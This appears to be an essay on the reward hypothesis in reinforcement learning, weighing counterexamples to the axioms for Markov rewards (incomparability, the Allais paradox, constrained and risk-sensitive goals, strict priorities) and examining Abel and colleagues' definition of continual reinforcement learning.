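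The theorem doesn't prove the hypothesis either. It shows that preferences over histories match rewards of a certain kind when they satisfy five axioms. To extend this result to "all of what we mean by goals and purposes", one would have to show that every goal is a preference relation over histories and that every such relation satisfies the axioms. These are claims about goals, and no calculation with utilities can establish them. Bowling and colleagues write in their abstract that their work will not end in "a simple affirmation or refutation".

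Hamidi and Deacon describe the result in stronger terms, calling the hypothesis "axiomatically settled", although they go on to challenge it as an account of living things. In *Three Dogmas*, Abel and colleagues emphasize that, because of the "if and only if", a designer who writes down a Markov reward has forced the goal to obey all five axioms, perhaps without considering whether it should. They add that there are probably other ways to describe goals besides preferences.

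Bowling and colleagues conclude that, under their assumptions, the hypothesis holds for Markov rewards if and only if the axioms do. The "only if" is also slightly too strong for policies, because the theorem concerns the ranking of all lotteries over histories, while the ranking of policies depends only on comparisons between long histories of equal length. Suppose a person values every history of two or more steps according to some Markov reward, but ranks single steps in the opposite order. This generally violates the fifth axiom, yet the reward still ranks every policy correctly, since one-step histories don't affect which policy is eventually better. The visitor's odd valuation of museum and coffee would be equally harmless if it affected only short afternoons and the visitor were choosing between policies for a lifetime. The greenhouse owner's goal does cause a problem for policies,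 because the conflict returns on every round.

Colaço Carr and colleagues prove that even when a goal violates the axioms and no reward function can express it, an optimal policy can exist and can satisfy a generalized version of the Bellman equation. An agent could in principle learn such a policy directly from people's comparisons, without first converting them into a reward.

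## Goals that break the conditions, and the replies

Critics of the reward hypothesis have proposed counterexamples to every axiom in the 2023 theorem except transitivity. Bowling and colleagues consider transitivity straightforward because a coherent goal can't involve ranking outcomes in a circle. A defender can reply that a counterexample isn't a reasonable goal, or can describe the agent's situation in more detail so that the axiom holds. These replies work much better for some axioms than for others.

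### Completeness

Completeness requires an agent to prefer one of any two lotteries or be indifferent between them, so it can't treat them as incomparable. Hadi reports that Gopnik objected to this in the March 2026 journal club discussion, using an example from the philosopher Bernard Williams. The painter Gauguin had obligations to his family and a drive to make art, and it is hard to see how anyone could put the two on a single preference scale.

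Bowling and colleagues and *Three Dogmas* both cite the philosopher Ruth Chang for this objection, but Chang's own position only partly supports it. In *Value Incomparability and Incommensurability*, Chang distinguishes incommensurability from incomparability. Two things are incommensurable if no unit of value can measure both. They are incomparable in a stated respect if, in that respect, neither is better, they aren't equally good, and no other relation of that kind holds between them. Chang gives justice and mercy as plausibly incommensurable values, but justice might still be better than mercy at promoting a secure and legitimate state. Bowling and colleagues cite the same pair as incomparable, which Chang's example does not show. In *Incomparability and Practical Reason*, Chang (1997) even argued that no two bearers of value are ever incomparable, and completeness is about bearers of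 value, such as histories, rather than abstract values.

Another of Chang's arguments, in *The possibility of parity* (2002), is more of a threat. Suppose a student choosing between careers in accounting and skydiving finds neither better, and still finds neither better after the accounting firm offers slightly more pay. If the careers had been exactly equal, the raise would have made accounting better, so they were not equal. Chang says the careers are "on a par", a fourth relation alongside better, worse and equal. Giving the careers the same utility can't represent parity, because the raise would then put accounting ahead. Treating parity as indifference violates transitivity, because the student would be indifferent between skydiving and accounting with or without the raise, yet would prefer accounting with the raise to accounting without it.

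Chang also argues that incommensurable values undermine expected utility theory, since the theory presupposes a common measure. This argument is less convincing, because von Neumann and Morgenstern construct a unit of value from a person's choices between lotteries rather than assuming one. Someone who can rank every lottery has a scale, whether or not justice and mercy share a unit. The student's case is harder to answer because the student has no such ranking.

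How much a designer loses by violating completeness is a separate matter. Robert Aumann's 1962 paper *Utility theory without the completeness axiom* shows that, under suitable versions of the other axioms, there is still a utility function that respects every preference the person does have:

$$L \succ M \implies u(L) > u(M), \qquad L \sim M \implies u(L) = u(M).$$

A numerical score can agree with all of a person's preferences and still compare options that the person has not compared. Suppose a town planner scores parks for trees and for play areas, and prefers one park to another only if it is at least as good on both scores and better on one. The planner prefers a park with scores (3, 1) to one with (1, 1) but has no view on (3, 1) against (1, 3). Adding the scores correctly puts (3, 1) ahead of (1, 1), by 4 to 2, but makes (3, 1) and (1, 3) tie at 4. Counting trees double would also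 respect the planner's preferences, but it would put (3, 1) ahead of (1, 3) by 7 to 5.

Such a utility fails the 2023 test, which requires the reward to reproduce the whole ranking and nothing more. But an agent that maximizes it never picks a park that the planner considers worse than another available park. However, the designer's arbitrary weights determine the choice when the planner has no view, which is harmless if the parks are similar but troubling in a case like Gauguin's.

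Hamidi and Deacon use biology to argue against completeness. Evolution produces organisms for different niches, and there is no fact about whether grass is better than grasshoppers. They conclude that an organism's ultimate goal, to persist and reproduce, has no complete ordering and therefore no reward. But the axiom concerns one agent's ranking of its own possible histories, not a ranking of species. A pass-or-fail standard such as survival is also complete, because it ranks every history in which the organism survives above every history in which it dies, and treats histories within each group as equally good. Hamidi and Deacon themselves say that evolution has no purposes, so its lack of a ranking is weak evidence about the goals of agents.

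### Independence and the Allais paradox

The economist Maurice Allais published the best-known challenge to independence in 1953. In the usual version, people make two choices, first between A and B and then between C and D. The columns show what each option pays, in millions of dollars, with a chance of 1%, 10% or 89%:

| Option | 1% | 10% | 89% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 5 | 1 |
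| C | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 5 | 0 |

Many people choose A over B, because A guarantees a million, but choose D over C. A and B pay the same in the last column, and so do C and D. In the other two columns, A pays the same as C, and B pays the same as D. By independence, anyone who prefers A to B must also prefer C to D. No assignment of utilities to sums of money can reproduce the popular choices.

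Bowling and colleagues reply to evidence of this kind, much of it collected by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, by distinguishing people's goals from their behaviour in pursuing them. Someone who sees the table laid out may well decide that one of the choices was a mistake, in which case the problem was in their behaviour rather than their goal. The reply doesn't work for someone who sees the table and stands by both choices. A defender could then say that winning nothing after turning down a guaranteed million is worse than just winning nothing, so the two zeros in the 1% column are different outcomes. This makes the choices consistent with the axiom, but if every awkward choice justifies a new kind of outcome, the axiom no longer rules anything out.

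### Constrained goals

The case against independence doesn't depend on human error. In a constrained MDP, the agent maximizes one reward while keeping the expected total of another above a threshold. Suppose a courier firm wants as much profit $r_1$ as possible, provided that its expected punctuality score $r_2$ is at least 0. Three ways of running a day have these results:

| Option | Profit $r_1$ | Punctuality $r_2$ | Meets the constraint |
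|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 0 | yes |
| Y | 4 | −1 | no |
| Z | 0 | 1 | yes |

The firm prefers X to Y, because Y breaks the constraint. Mixing X half and half with Z gives (0.5, 0.5), and mixing Y with Z in the same way gives (2, 0). Both mixtures meet the constraint, but the one containing Y earns more, so the firm prefers it, and this reversal violates independence.

Continuity fails too. If we add an option W with results (2, 0), the firm prefers W to X and X to Y. Continuity requires some mixture of W and Y to be exactly as good as X. But any mixture that contains Y has negative expected punctuality, which makes it worse than X, and W alone is better than X. Bowling and colleagues make the same two arguments with an environment that has four histories. Their example seems to contain a slip, because they treat one history as meeting the constraint in the first argument and as breaking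 it in the second.

The computer scientist Csaba Szepesvári examined such goals in a blog post, *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020). Folding the constraint into a single reward $r_1 + \lambda r_2$, where $\lambda$ is the weight given to punctuality, does not capture the goal. If the firm can choose only among X, Y and Z, its best policy is to toss a fair coin between Y and Z, which earns a profit of 2 and just meets the constraint. The combined reward is 1 for X, $4 - \lambda$ for Y and $\lambda$ for Z. When $\lambda$ is below 2, Y is best, and when it is above 2, Z is best. At exactly 2 the coin toss is optimal, but so is choosing Y every day, which breaks the constraint. No other reward can make the coin toss better than both Y and Z, because its value is always halfway between theirs.

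Szepesvári shows that constrained problems lack other conveniences of ordinary MDPs. In a two-state example, the agent earns one reward but loses another by moving from left to right. If it starts on the left 80% of the time, it should stay there with probability 0.75, and if it starts on the left half the time or less, it should always move. The best policy depends on where the agent is likely to start, while an ordinary MDP has a policy that is best from every state. Random behaviour may also be hard to justify to customers, but if a designer requires a deterministic, memoryless policy, even finding out whether any such policy meets the constraints is NP-hard.

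Szepesvári proposes a solution that still uses reward. The agent learns from the combined reward while a second procedure keeps adjusting $\lambda$, raising it when the policy breaks the constraint and lowering it otherwise. In a small simulation, the policy settled down when $\lambda$ changed faster than the policy, but kept swinging between the two extremes when $\lambda$ changed more slowly.

*Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2021) extends this idea to goals that depend on how an agent divides its time, such as having a museum's guard robot spend half its time in each of two rooms. As with the equal mix of rock, paper and scissors, no fixed reward makes the even split the only best choice. Zahavy and colleagues recast such problems as a game in which the agent maximizes the current reward and an opponent keeps changing it. On this view, reward is enough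 only because it changes. If the robot lingers in one room, for example, the reward there falls.

Bowling and colleagues reply that constrained objectives don't always fit their notion of a goal. Another possible reply is that, if the firm's contract is about average punctuality over a year, the firm can treat the whole year's record as the outcome and rank any year that falls short below any year that doesn't. This ranking can satisfy independence, although the couriers now have to keep a running total. But it is a slightly different goal, because the firm has to meet the standard in the year that actually happens, not just on average across the years that might have happened.

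### Biological drives and a common currency

Hamidi and Deacon apply the constrained case to living things. They accept that a scalar reward can represent many drives, since one formula can combine hunger, thirst and temperature, and the state can record how their importance changes. But they object to treating a drive as a quantity to maximize. A bacterium has to keep its acidity, temperature and salt balance within lethal limits, and gains nothing from maximizing any of them. Their example of a goal is to gather food while keeping risk within a "survival budget". This is a constrained MDP, and it might require an animal to forage at random half the time.

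It is doubtful that lethal limits lead to a constrained MDP. An animal dies when its actual temperature is too high, whatever its average temperature across possible futures. A reward of 1 for every day alive captures this if the state includes the animal's temperature, and this reward doesn't push the temperature towards an extreme. Independence fails only if the animal has a limit on its expected risk, which a lethal limit doesn't imply.

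The neuroscientist Michael DeWeese defended reward at the same journal club. By Hadi's account, DeWeese argued that brains have a common currency, roughly dopamine, for things as different as eating an apple and walking on the beach, and that apparent violations of the axioms might come from shortcuts a limited brain takes. Hamidi and Deacon cite contrary evidence, including a 2024 finding that individual dopamine neurons signal errors about different features instead of all broadcasting the same number. They also cite simulations in which agents with several competing "selves" did better in complex, changing environments than agents with a single reward.

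This evidence isn't conclusive, because a brain could keep its signals separate and combine them only when it makes a choice. Even a common currency wouldn't be enough for the reward hypothesis, because a brain could give every gamble a single score and still violate independence, for example if the score were the average payoff minus a penalty for risk.

### Risk

One way to express a dislike of risk is to score a policy by the mean of its total reward minus $\lambda$ times the variance. In an example that Bowling and colleagues describe, the agent first receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses whether to take 0 or 1. The main policies compare as follows:

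| Second reward | Possible totals | Mean | Variance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1 | 1 or 2 | 1.5 | 0.25 | $1.5 - 0.25\lambda$ |
| Always 0 | 0 or 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | $0.5 - 0.25\lambda$ |
| Opposite of the first | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

When $\lambda$ exceeds 2, the best choice is the opposite of the first reward, so the agent has to remember the first reward. A Markov reward always has an optimal policy that needs no memory, so no Markov reward fits this goal. Bowling and colleagues say the goal violates the fifth axiom and suggest adding the first reward to the state.

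That repairs only part of the problem, because independence fails as well. Let $\lambda = 1$. A certain 0 scores 0, while a 5% chance of 10 has a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 4.75, and so scores −4.25. The certain 0 is better. Now mix each half and half with a certain 10:

- The first mixture is a 50% chance of 10. Its mean is 5, its variance is 25 and its score is −20.
- The second is a 52.5% chance of 10. Its mean is 5.25, its variance is about 24.94 and its score is about −19.69.

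The order has reversed, so no utility function can reproduce the ranking, even one that takes the whole history into account.

With $\lambda = 4$, taking the opposite of the first reward scores 1 and always taking 1 scores 0.5, so the agent plans to take the opposite. If the first reward turns out to be 1, no uncertainty remains, and the agent can get a total of 2 by taking another 1 or a total of 1 by sticking to the plan. If it applies the same formula again, it abandons the plan. Dynamic programming works backwards from the last step and makes the same choice, so it finds the wrong policy even when the state includes the first reward.

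A defender of the reward hypothesis can fairly question whether this goal is reasonable. Someone who prefers a certain 0 to a 5% chance of 10 is turning down a possible gain that carries no risk of loss. A penalty on variance also penalizes unexpectedly good outcomes, which few people who dislike risk want to avoid.

Some risk-averse goals can be expressed as Markov rewards if the discount can depend on the step, so Abel and colleagues are too broad when they write in *Three Dogmas* that independence rules out risk-sensitive objectives. Suppose a person values a total of $T$ at $1 - 2^{-T}$. A guaranteed total of 1 is worth 0.5, while a coin toss between 0 and 2 is worth only 0.375, so the person avoids the gamble. All five axioms hold as long as no payment is negative, because each payment $k$ can be given a reward of $1 - 2^{-k}$ and a discount of $2^{-k}$. Two payments of 1 are then worth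 $0.5 + 0.5 \cdot 0.5 = 0.75$, which equals $1 - 2^{-2}$.

### Continuity and strict priorities

Strict priorities violate continuity but not completeness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* describes a relation that the philosopher James Griffin calls "trumping", in which even the smallest amount of one value outranks any amount of another. Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics have this structure, since not harming people comes before everything else. A more ordinary example is choosing the route most likely to reach a destination and, among equally likely routes, the fastest.

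Shakerinava and colleagues turn the idea into an axiom called "Safety First". Let $o^\dagger$ be a disaster, and let $p$ and $q$ be any lotteries without it. For every $\varepsilon > 0$, the axiom requires

$$\varepsilon\, o^\dagger + (1-\varepsilon)\, p \prec q.$$

Even the smallest chance of disaster makes a lottery worse than every safe one. If $p$ and $q$ are both safe and $p$ is better, continuity would require some mixture of $p$ and the disaster to be exactly as good as $q$. No such mixture exists, because $p$ alone is better than $q$, and adding any chance of disaster makes it worse than $q$.

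Such an agent needs two numbers for each choice, the probability of staying safe and the expected reward. Shakerinava and colleagues illustrate this with a four-step journey on which leaving certain places carries a 10% risk of disaster. At one fork, the agent gives up a high reward for a safer path. At another, both paths are equally risky, so it follows the reward. They prove that preferences which satisfy memorylessness and all the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms except continuity have utilities of the form

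$$u(e \cdot \tau) = r(e) + \Gamma(e)\, u(\tau),$$

where $r(e)$ is a list of rewards in order of priority and $\Gamma(e)$ is a matrix in place of the discount. Unless an event ends everything that matters, the matrix has positive numbers on its diagonal and zeros above it. A higher priority can therefore affect the entry for a lower one, but not the other way round. Shakerinava and colleagues find that optimal policies keep many of the convenient properties they have with a single reward, which is not true of constrained MDPs.

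The usual reply is that nobody has such priorities. A parent who drives to the shop for milk accepts a tiny risk of a fatal accident, but a parent who strictly put safety first would stay home if that were even slightly safer. Lower priorities matter only when options tie exactly on the higher ones, which rarely happens when an agent estimates risks from data.

A large finite penalty often gives the same behaviour. Suppose a robot can earn 100 on a route with a one-in-a-thousand chance of injuring someone, or 1 on a perfectly safe route. Any penalty for injury above 99,000 makes it take the safe route. A known, finite environment has only finitely many deterministic, memoryless policies to compare, so some penalty is always large enough. But if the chance of injury is one in a million, the penalty has to exceed 99 million, and no single penalty works for every environment. The objection is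 therefore strongest against the 2023 reading of the hypothesis, which requires a reward that is right in all environments. It is weak when the designer knows where the robot will work.

### Goals that depend on the past

The greenhouse owner's goal violated the fifth axiom because the best fertilizer in one greenhouse depended on the choice in the other. Ordinary obligations have the same structure. Someone who promised to visit a friend prefers going to staying home, while someone in the same place with the same options who made no promise may prefer to stay.

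Goals that each satisfy the fifth axiom can also violate it when combined. Suppose a company adds its owner's reward, discounted by 0.9 per year, to its manager's, discounted by 0.5. The two rewards start with equal weight, but after five years the owner's has a weight of about 0.59 and the manager's about 0.03. A project that the company would reject today could be its favourite in five years' time, so no single discount describes its preferences. Bowling and colleagues cite a 2022 proof by Pitis and others that some problems with several objectives can't be reduced to a single objective.

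The strongest reply for this axiom is to enlarge the state, adding a calendar for the company and one bit of memory for the person who made a promise. The objection then becomes that enlarging the state makes learning harder. Ten promises, each kept or not, multiply the number of states by 1,024, so an environment with a thousand states becomes one with about a million, and Q-learning has to try every action in each of them.

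Sometimes such a goal can be handled by adding a single number to the state. Suppose a gambler needs to finish with at least 10 and can choose between a certain 5 and a coin toss between 0 and 10. If the gambler already has 9, the certain 5 is better, because it always succeeds and the coin toss succeeds only half the time. The coin toss is better for a gambler who has nothing, because 5 would not be enough. *Stock-augmented* methods therefore include in the state a running record of the rewards so far, called the stock. The agent also needs to know the probabilities of different totals, because both options have the same average reward of 5. Distributional reinforcement learning estimates these probabilities instead of the mean.

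*Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* identifies the objectives for which this combination works and proves performance bounds for it. Its applications include trading off constraint violations against expected reward. Once the state includes the stock, a designer can convert the objective into an ordinary reward. But the paper shows that classic dynamic programming can't optimize everything that the distributional version can, even when the state includes the stock.

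### Other languages for goals

Abel and Ho treat the choice between rewards, constraints and the rest as a choice of language, to be judged both by what it can express and by how easy it is to compute with. They compile a table of goal languages in which "Markov" means as expressive as Markov reward and "Markov+" means more expressive. Some of its entries are below, with the main costs:

| Goal language | Rating by Abel and Ho | Main cost |
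|---|---|---|
| Markov reward | Markov | Goals must satisfy the axioms |
| Average reward | Markov+ | Harder to compute than discounted reward |
| Constrained | Markov+ | The best policy may be random and depend on the start |
| Lexicographic | Markov+ | Several values to learn; low priorities rarely matter |
| Distributional | Markov | The agent must learn probabilities, not just a mean |
| Temporal logic | Markov+, with time | The state must track progress through the formula |
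| Reward programs | Markov+, with time | Depends on the program |

The ratings depend on what counts as a Markov reward. Average reward gets a plus, although the 2023 theorem covers it by allowing a discount of 1 in its sums. Abel and Ho rate the distributional language as only "Markov" because the mean of the distribution is the usual value. The stock-augmented goals go further because they also use the rest of the distribution.

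A language can also make goals easier to combine. Abel and Ho give the example of a rat that knows how to collect a big cheese and a small blue one, and how to collect the big cheese and a small pink one. If it averages the two routes, it may go straight to the big cheese and miss both small ones, so it has to combine the goals first and then plan a new route. In logic, goals are easy to combine because "and" joins "run the marathon" and "don't get injured" into one goal. Temporal logic adds words such as "until" and "always", so a designer can require a robot to visit the pharmacy before the ward. Abel and Ho note that, under a few assumptions, rewards can also have operations corresponding to "and", "or" and "not".

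Using several rewards at once is the most direct extension. Bowling and colleagues give the example of a taxi that has to balance safety, punctuality and energy use. Miura proved in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* that separate rewards are strictly more expressive than one. But somebody still has to specify which combinations are acceptable, or the agent has no way to choose among the possible compromises.

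Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025), in *Goals and the Structure of Experience*, define a goal as any ranking of probability distributions over sequences of actions and observations. The courier firm's constraint and the penalty for variance both fit this definition because it doesn't impose independence. Amir and colleagues also derive the agent's states from its goal. If a walker only wants to reach the park, all routes there belong to one class, but if the walker also wants coffee, the routes past the café form a separate class. Because the definition is so general, the usual guarantees of dynamic programming no longer follow from it.

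Ringstrom and Schrater (2025), in *A Unified Theory of Compositionality, Modularity, and Interpretability in Markov Decision Processes*, argue for dropping the reward function altogether. They think that reward maximization makes plans hard to interpret and reuse, and call the reward hypothesis a barrier to progress on problems as large as the video game *The Legend of Zelda*. In place of a reward, they use a goal function $f_g(x, a)$, the probability that action $a$ in state $x$ achieves the goal, and a constraint function $f_c(x, a)$, the probability that it breaks no constraint. The best achievable probability of success, $\kappa^*$, satisfies

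$$\kappa^*(x) = \max_a \Big[ f_g f_c + (1 - f_g)\, f_c \sum_{x'} P(x' \mid x, a)\, \kappa^*(x') \Big],$$

where both functions are evaluated at $(x, a)$. Among the actions that achieve this maximum, the agent picks the one expected to succeed soonest.

Suppose a robot is trying to open a lock. Each attempt has a 50% chance of opening it and, independently, a 10% chance of setting off an alarm, which counts as failure. The probability $\kappa$ that the robot eventually succeeds satisfies $\kappa = 0.45 + 0.45\,\kappa$, so it is about 0.82. Ringstrom and Schrater also record where and when each success or failure would happen. For example, the lock opens on the first attempt with probability 0.45 and on the second with probability 0.2025. A planner can chain these records together. If the robot then has a 90% chance of crossing the next room safely, the whole plan has about a 0.74 chance of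 success, and an engineer can see from the records how it is likely to fail. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a value of 0.74 could be a probability of success, a delayed reward or a mixture of several rewards.

Storing this detail takes more memory than storing a value function. A full table for 1,000 states and 100 time steps has 100 million entries for successes alone, compared with 1,000 for a value function. Ringstrom and Schrater reduce the memory needed by splitting large problems into parts and planning at the level of goals. Unlike Q-learning, their method also needs a model of how the world responds to actions.

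Ringstrom and Schrater's equation departs less from reward than they suggest. If $f_g f_c$ is the reward and $(1 - f_g) f_c$ is the discount, it is the Bellman equation for a Markov reward with a step-dependent discount, which is the form in the 2023 theorem. Only the preference for speed among equally reliable plans goes beyond that form, because it ranks reliability strictly above speed. Their case against reward is therefore mainly about what a planner should store and reuse, and it gives little reason to think that reward cannot express these goals.

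## The 2023 definition of an agent that never stops learning

The second complaint in *Three Dogmas* is that researchers treat learning as a search that ends when the agent finds a solution. A program learns backgammon or Go by playing a vast number of games, and can stop learning once it plays well enough. Abel and colleagues see the same assumption in standard test problems such as Atari games, where an agent practises until it reaches a goal.

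MDPs encourage this view. Every finite discounted MDP has an optimal policy that never needs to change, so it is natural to look for algorithms that provably converge to it. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, call the resulting practice "train-then-fix". For example, the developers of the backgammon program TD-Gammon and the Go program AlphaGo stopped their programs from learning before entering them in competition. Sometimes this does no harm, as with a program that has provably solved checkers. But even an industrial robot arm that repeats one movement can benefit from continued learning, because the best way to make the movement slowly changes as its joints wear out.

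Abel and colleagues propose that researchers also study learning as endless adaptation. Hadi reports that in 2026 Abel compared this to what the writer James Carse called an infinite game, which people play in order to keep playing. Because there is no final solution to aim for, researchers need new ways to score an agent. Bowling and Elelimy (2025) propose some in *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning*.

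### Earlier versions of the idea

The idea is about thirty years old. Ring (1994), in *Continual Learning in Reinforcement Environments*, described continual learning as the constant development of complex behaviours "with no final end in mind", in which the agent builds each new skill on the ones it already has. Ring's program, CHILD, used a neural network that added parts to itself as it learned to predict sequences of events. After solving one task, it could use its skills to learn similar but harder tasks faster.

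Eleven years later, *Toward a Formal Framework for Continual Learning* (Ring, 2005) moved away from MDPs, partly because moving a reward slightly can change the values of many states, which makes it hard to reuse what the agent has learned. In Ring's framework, each history and policy together give a probability distribution over possible futures. The agent repeatedly fits a model to its whole history, uses the model to predict reward and adjusts its policy. Since it is always rebuilding the model, its short-term objectives may change at any moment, and it has no fixed task to complete. The framework describes a very general learning problem but gives no test of whether an agent has stopped learning.

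Abel and colleagues quote a related point from Sutton and Barto, that the agent keeps "trying to increase the amount of reward" whether or not it ever reaches the maximum. They cite page 10 of the 2018 textbook, but Hadi reports that Henley Smith, a participant in the 2026 discussion, said the passage was in the 2015 draft and not in the published edition. Smith appears to be right, because the passage ends the "Limitations and Scope" section on page 10 of the draft, and the same section of the 2018 edition ends without it. The passage would give the complaint only limited support anyway, because an agent could always try to increase its reward and still have nothing left to learn once it had found an optimal policy.

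### Learning as switching

In their 2023 paper, Abel and colleagues define "never stop learning" only in terms of behaviour. They begin with an *agent basis* $\Lambda_B$, any non-empty set of agent functions. Its members are the behaviours that count as fixed. If the agent uses a neural network, for example, each setting of the weights could be one member.

A *learning rule* is a function $\sigma : \mathcal{H} \to \Lambda_B$ that picks a member of the basis after each history. An agent $\lambda$ follows the rule if it always acts as the chosen member would:

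$$\lambda(h) = \sigma(h)(h).$$

On the right-hand side, $\sigma(h)$ is the chosen member, and the second $(h)$ is the history that member responds to. A basis *generates* a set of agents in an environment if every agent in the set has a learning rule that makes this equation true for every history the agent could encounter there.

A garden sprinkler waters the left bed and the right bed in turn. A basis containing two constant policies, "always left" and "always right", can generate this agent, although neither policy alternates. The learning rule picks "always left" after an even number of steps and "always right" after an odd number. An appendix to the 2023 paper has an abstract version of this agent.

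The other definition concerns what happens in the long run. An agent *sometimes reaches* a basis if there is a possible history $h$ and a member $\lambda_B$ such that

$$\lambda(hh') = \lambda_B(hh') \quad \text{for every possible continuation } h'.$$

After $h$, the agent behaves like that one member forever, so its search is over. If no such history exists, the agent *never reaches* the basis. The sprinkler never reaches the two constant policies, because it always changes beds at the next step. If it had a sensor that could report a blocked pipe, and watered only the left bed after such a report, it would sometimes reach the basis, however unlikely a blocked pipe was, because one possible history is enough.

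### Why every agent counts as switching

Abel and colleagues prove that for any agent in any environment, infinitely many bases generate the agent without containing it. They number the possible histories and construct two base agents. One copies the original agent on even-numbered histories and does something else on odd-numbered ones, and the other does the reverse. Always switching to the one that copies the original agent on the current history reproduces that agent exactly. The same method works with any larger number of base agents.

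The thermostat from earlier shows how this works if we number each history by its length:

| Step | Thermostat | First base agent | Second base agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | **off** | **off** | heat |
| 1 | **off** | heat | **off** |
| 2 | **heat** | **heat** | off |
| 3 | **heat** | off | **heat** |

Abel and colleagues treat this implicit search through a basis as the "behavioral signature of learning", but say only that an agent acts *as if* it were searching. That caution is necessary because the base agents here are just copies of the thermostat with deliberate mistakes, and the switching avoids those mistakes. The theorem shows that such a description is always available, but it doesn't show that the thermostat has learned anything.

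### Continual agents and continual problems

An agent is a *continual learning agent* relative to a basis if the basis generates it and it never reaches the basis. A program that adjusts its network's weights forever can satisfy this definition, and the sprinkler satisfies it relative to the two constant policies.

To define a continual problem, Abel and colleagues need a standard of performance. A reinforcement learning problem consists of an environment $e$, a set $\Lambda$ of agents from which a designer can choose, and a performance measure $v$, such as the average reward per step. The best agents are

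$$\Lambda^* = \arg\max_{\lambda \in \Lambda} v(\lambda, e).$$

The basis must contain only some of the agents in $\Lambda$ but generate all of them. The problem is one of *continual reinforcement learning* if no agent in $\Lambda^*$ ever reaches the basis.

Under the definition, a problem is continual only if none of the best agents ever stops learning. With a discount of 0.5, the can-collecting robot's reckless and cautious policies were equally good, so an agent could switch between them forever and still be one of the best. But an agent that stays with the cautious policy is also one of the best, so the problem is not continual.

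By definition, the best agents in a continual problem never reach the basis. Each member of the basis has reached it from the start, since it always behaves like itself, so no member is optimal in a continual problem.

The reverse does not hold. Suppose an agent faces the keypad lock with the code 3-1-4, and its performance is the probability that the door ever opens. Let the basis contain ten policies, each of which presses the same digit forever. None of them can open the door, so none is optimal. One of the best agents presses 3, then 1, then 4 forever. It settles on a member of the basis at the third press, so the problem isn't continual.

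Behdin and colleagues overlook this when they argue that the best agent can't stop searching because no policy within its reach is optimal. They do, however, describe four kinds of change that could supply the missing premise:

- The agent's own actions can change its environment, as when a recommendation system shifts its users' tastes.
- The environment can change independently of the agent.
- The designers can revise the goal.
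- Situations can arise that never came up in training.

If such changes never end and each calls for a different policy, the best agent does have to keep switching.

Abel and colleagues also point out that the basis in a continual problem is always limited, because it lacks the best agents. The limit may come from memory or computing power, and the big world hypothesis implies that every real agent has such limits.

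### Why no general test exists

Abel and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always decide whether an agent sometimes reaches a basis. They imagine an environment that displays the successive states of a computer as it runs a program. An agent in this environment reports "not yet" until the display shows that the program has halted, and "halted" from then on. The basis contains a single agent, which always reports "halted". The first agent sometimes reaches this basis if and only if the program eventually halts. An algorithm that could always decide whether an agent sometimes reaches a basis would therefore solve the halting problem, and Turing proved that no algorithm can do that.

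They use a similar argument to show that no algorithm can always decide whether a basis generates a given set of agents. This time the agent does nothing until the program halts and then presses a button. A basis whose only member never presses the button generates this agent if and only if the program runs forever.

These results rule out a universal test for whether an agent will ever stop learning, but Abel and colleagues expect that some special cases are easier. For example, if the agent, the environment and a short list of base agents all have finitely many states, a computer can check every combination of their states.

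### The Q-learning experiment

To illustrate the definition, Abel and colleagues built an environment that switches among 10 hidden MDPs. The agent moves around a grid whose walls and reward locations depend on the active MDP. The environment has a 0.001 probability of switching at each step, so an MDP lasts about 1,000 steps on average. The agent sees its position but not which MDP is active, and each MDP has a different optimal policy.

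"A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning" compared two versions of Q-learning. Both took a random action with probability 0.15 and otherwise the action with the highest estimated value. One used a constant step size of 0.1, so each new experience moved the relevant estimate a tenth of the way towards the latest evidence. The other gradually reduced its step size to zero. The basis consisted of all policies that explore at this rate and use a fixed set of estimates. Over 250 runs, the version with the constant step size earned a higher average reward.

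Abel and colleagues call the conclusion unsurprising. With a step size of 0.1, an old estimate loses over 90% of its weight after 22 updates, because $0.9^{22} \approx 0.098$. If the step size shrinks as $1/n$, where $n$ counts the updates, an estimate based on 10,000 updates takes another 90,000 to lose 90% of its weight. By then the environment will probably have switched many times. Abel and colleagues built the environment so that no fixed policy from the basis would stay optimal. The experiment therefore illustrates the definition but doesn't show how common such problems are.

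In a 2007 result that Behdin and colleagues cite, Sutton and others showed that an agent that keeps tracking can outperform one that converges, even in an environment that never changes, provided the agent's observations don't reveal the full state.

In the experiment, even an agent with a step size of $1/n$ strictly counts as a continual learner. Its corrections become tiny, but they can still add up to a change of policy if one MDP stays active for long enough. Because an MDP can stay active for any finite length of time, the agent never reaches the basis. It stops learning in the strict sense only if its step size becomes exactly zero or shrinks much faster than $1/n$. Abel and colleagues mention looser versions of "reaches", in which the agent only has to settle with high probability or come close enough to a member of the basis. These would fit the usual idea of convergence better.

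### Changing the basis

The main objection to the definition is that whether an agent counts as a continual learner depends on the basis. Relative to the two constant policies, the sprinkler is a continual learner. But if the basis contains every policy that chooses a bed according to the time, it includes the sprinkler's own rule, "left on even steps, right on odd steps". The sprinkler has then reached the basis from the start, so it counts as an agent that never learns, even though neither it nor the garden has changed.

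Whether a problem is continual can also depend on the basis. In *Ergodic Risk Measures*, Rojas and Lee (2025) describe an environment with one state and two actions. The first action gives the higher reward for a fixed number of steps, then the second does for another fixed number, and the cycle repeats forever. They count this as a continual problem because the best agent never settles on one stationary behaviour. But an agent with a clock could follow the schedule from the first step, so relative to a basis of fixed schedules there is nothing left to learn.

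Abel and colleagues prove that any continual problem stops being continual if the designer adds the best agents to the basis, provided that the enlarged basis still leaves out some available agents.

Individual agents are even easier to reclassify, because every agent is a continual learner relative to some basis and not relative to another. An agent reaches any basis that contains it, so it isn't a continual learner relative to that basis. But it never reaches the basis formed by its two flawed copies, because it always disagrees with each of them at every other step if we number histories by length, as in the thermostat table. The thermostat is a continual learner even without a contrived basis if the weather keeps changing, since it then never settles on either "always heat" or "always off".

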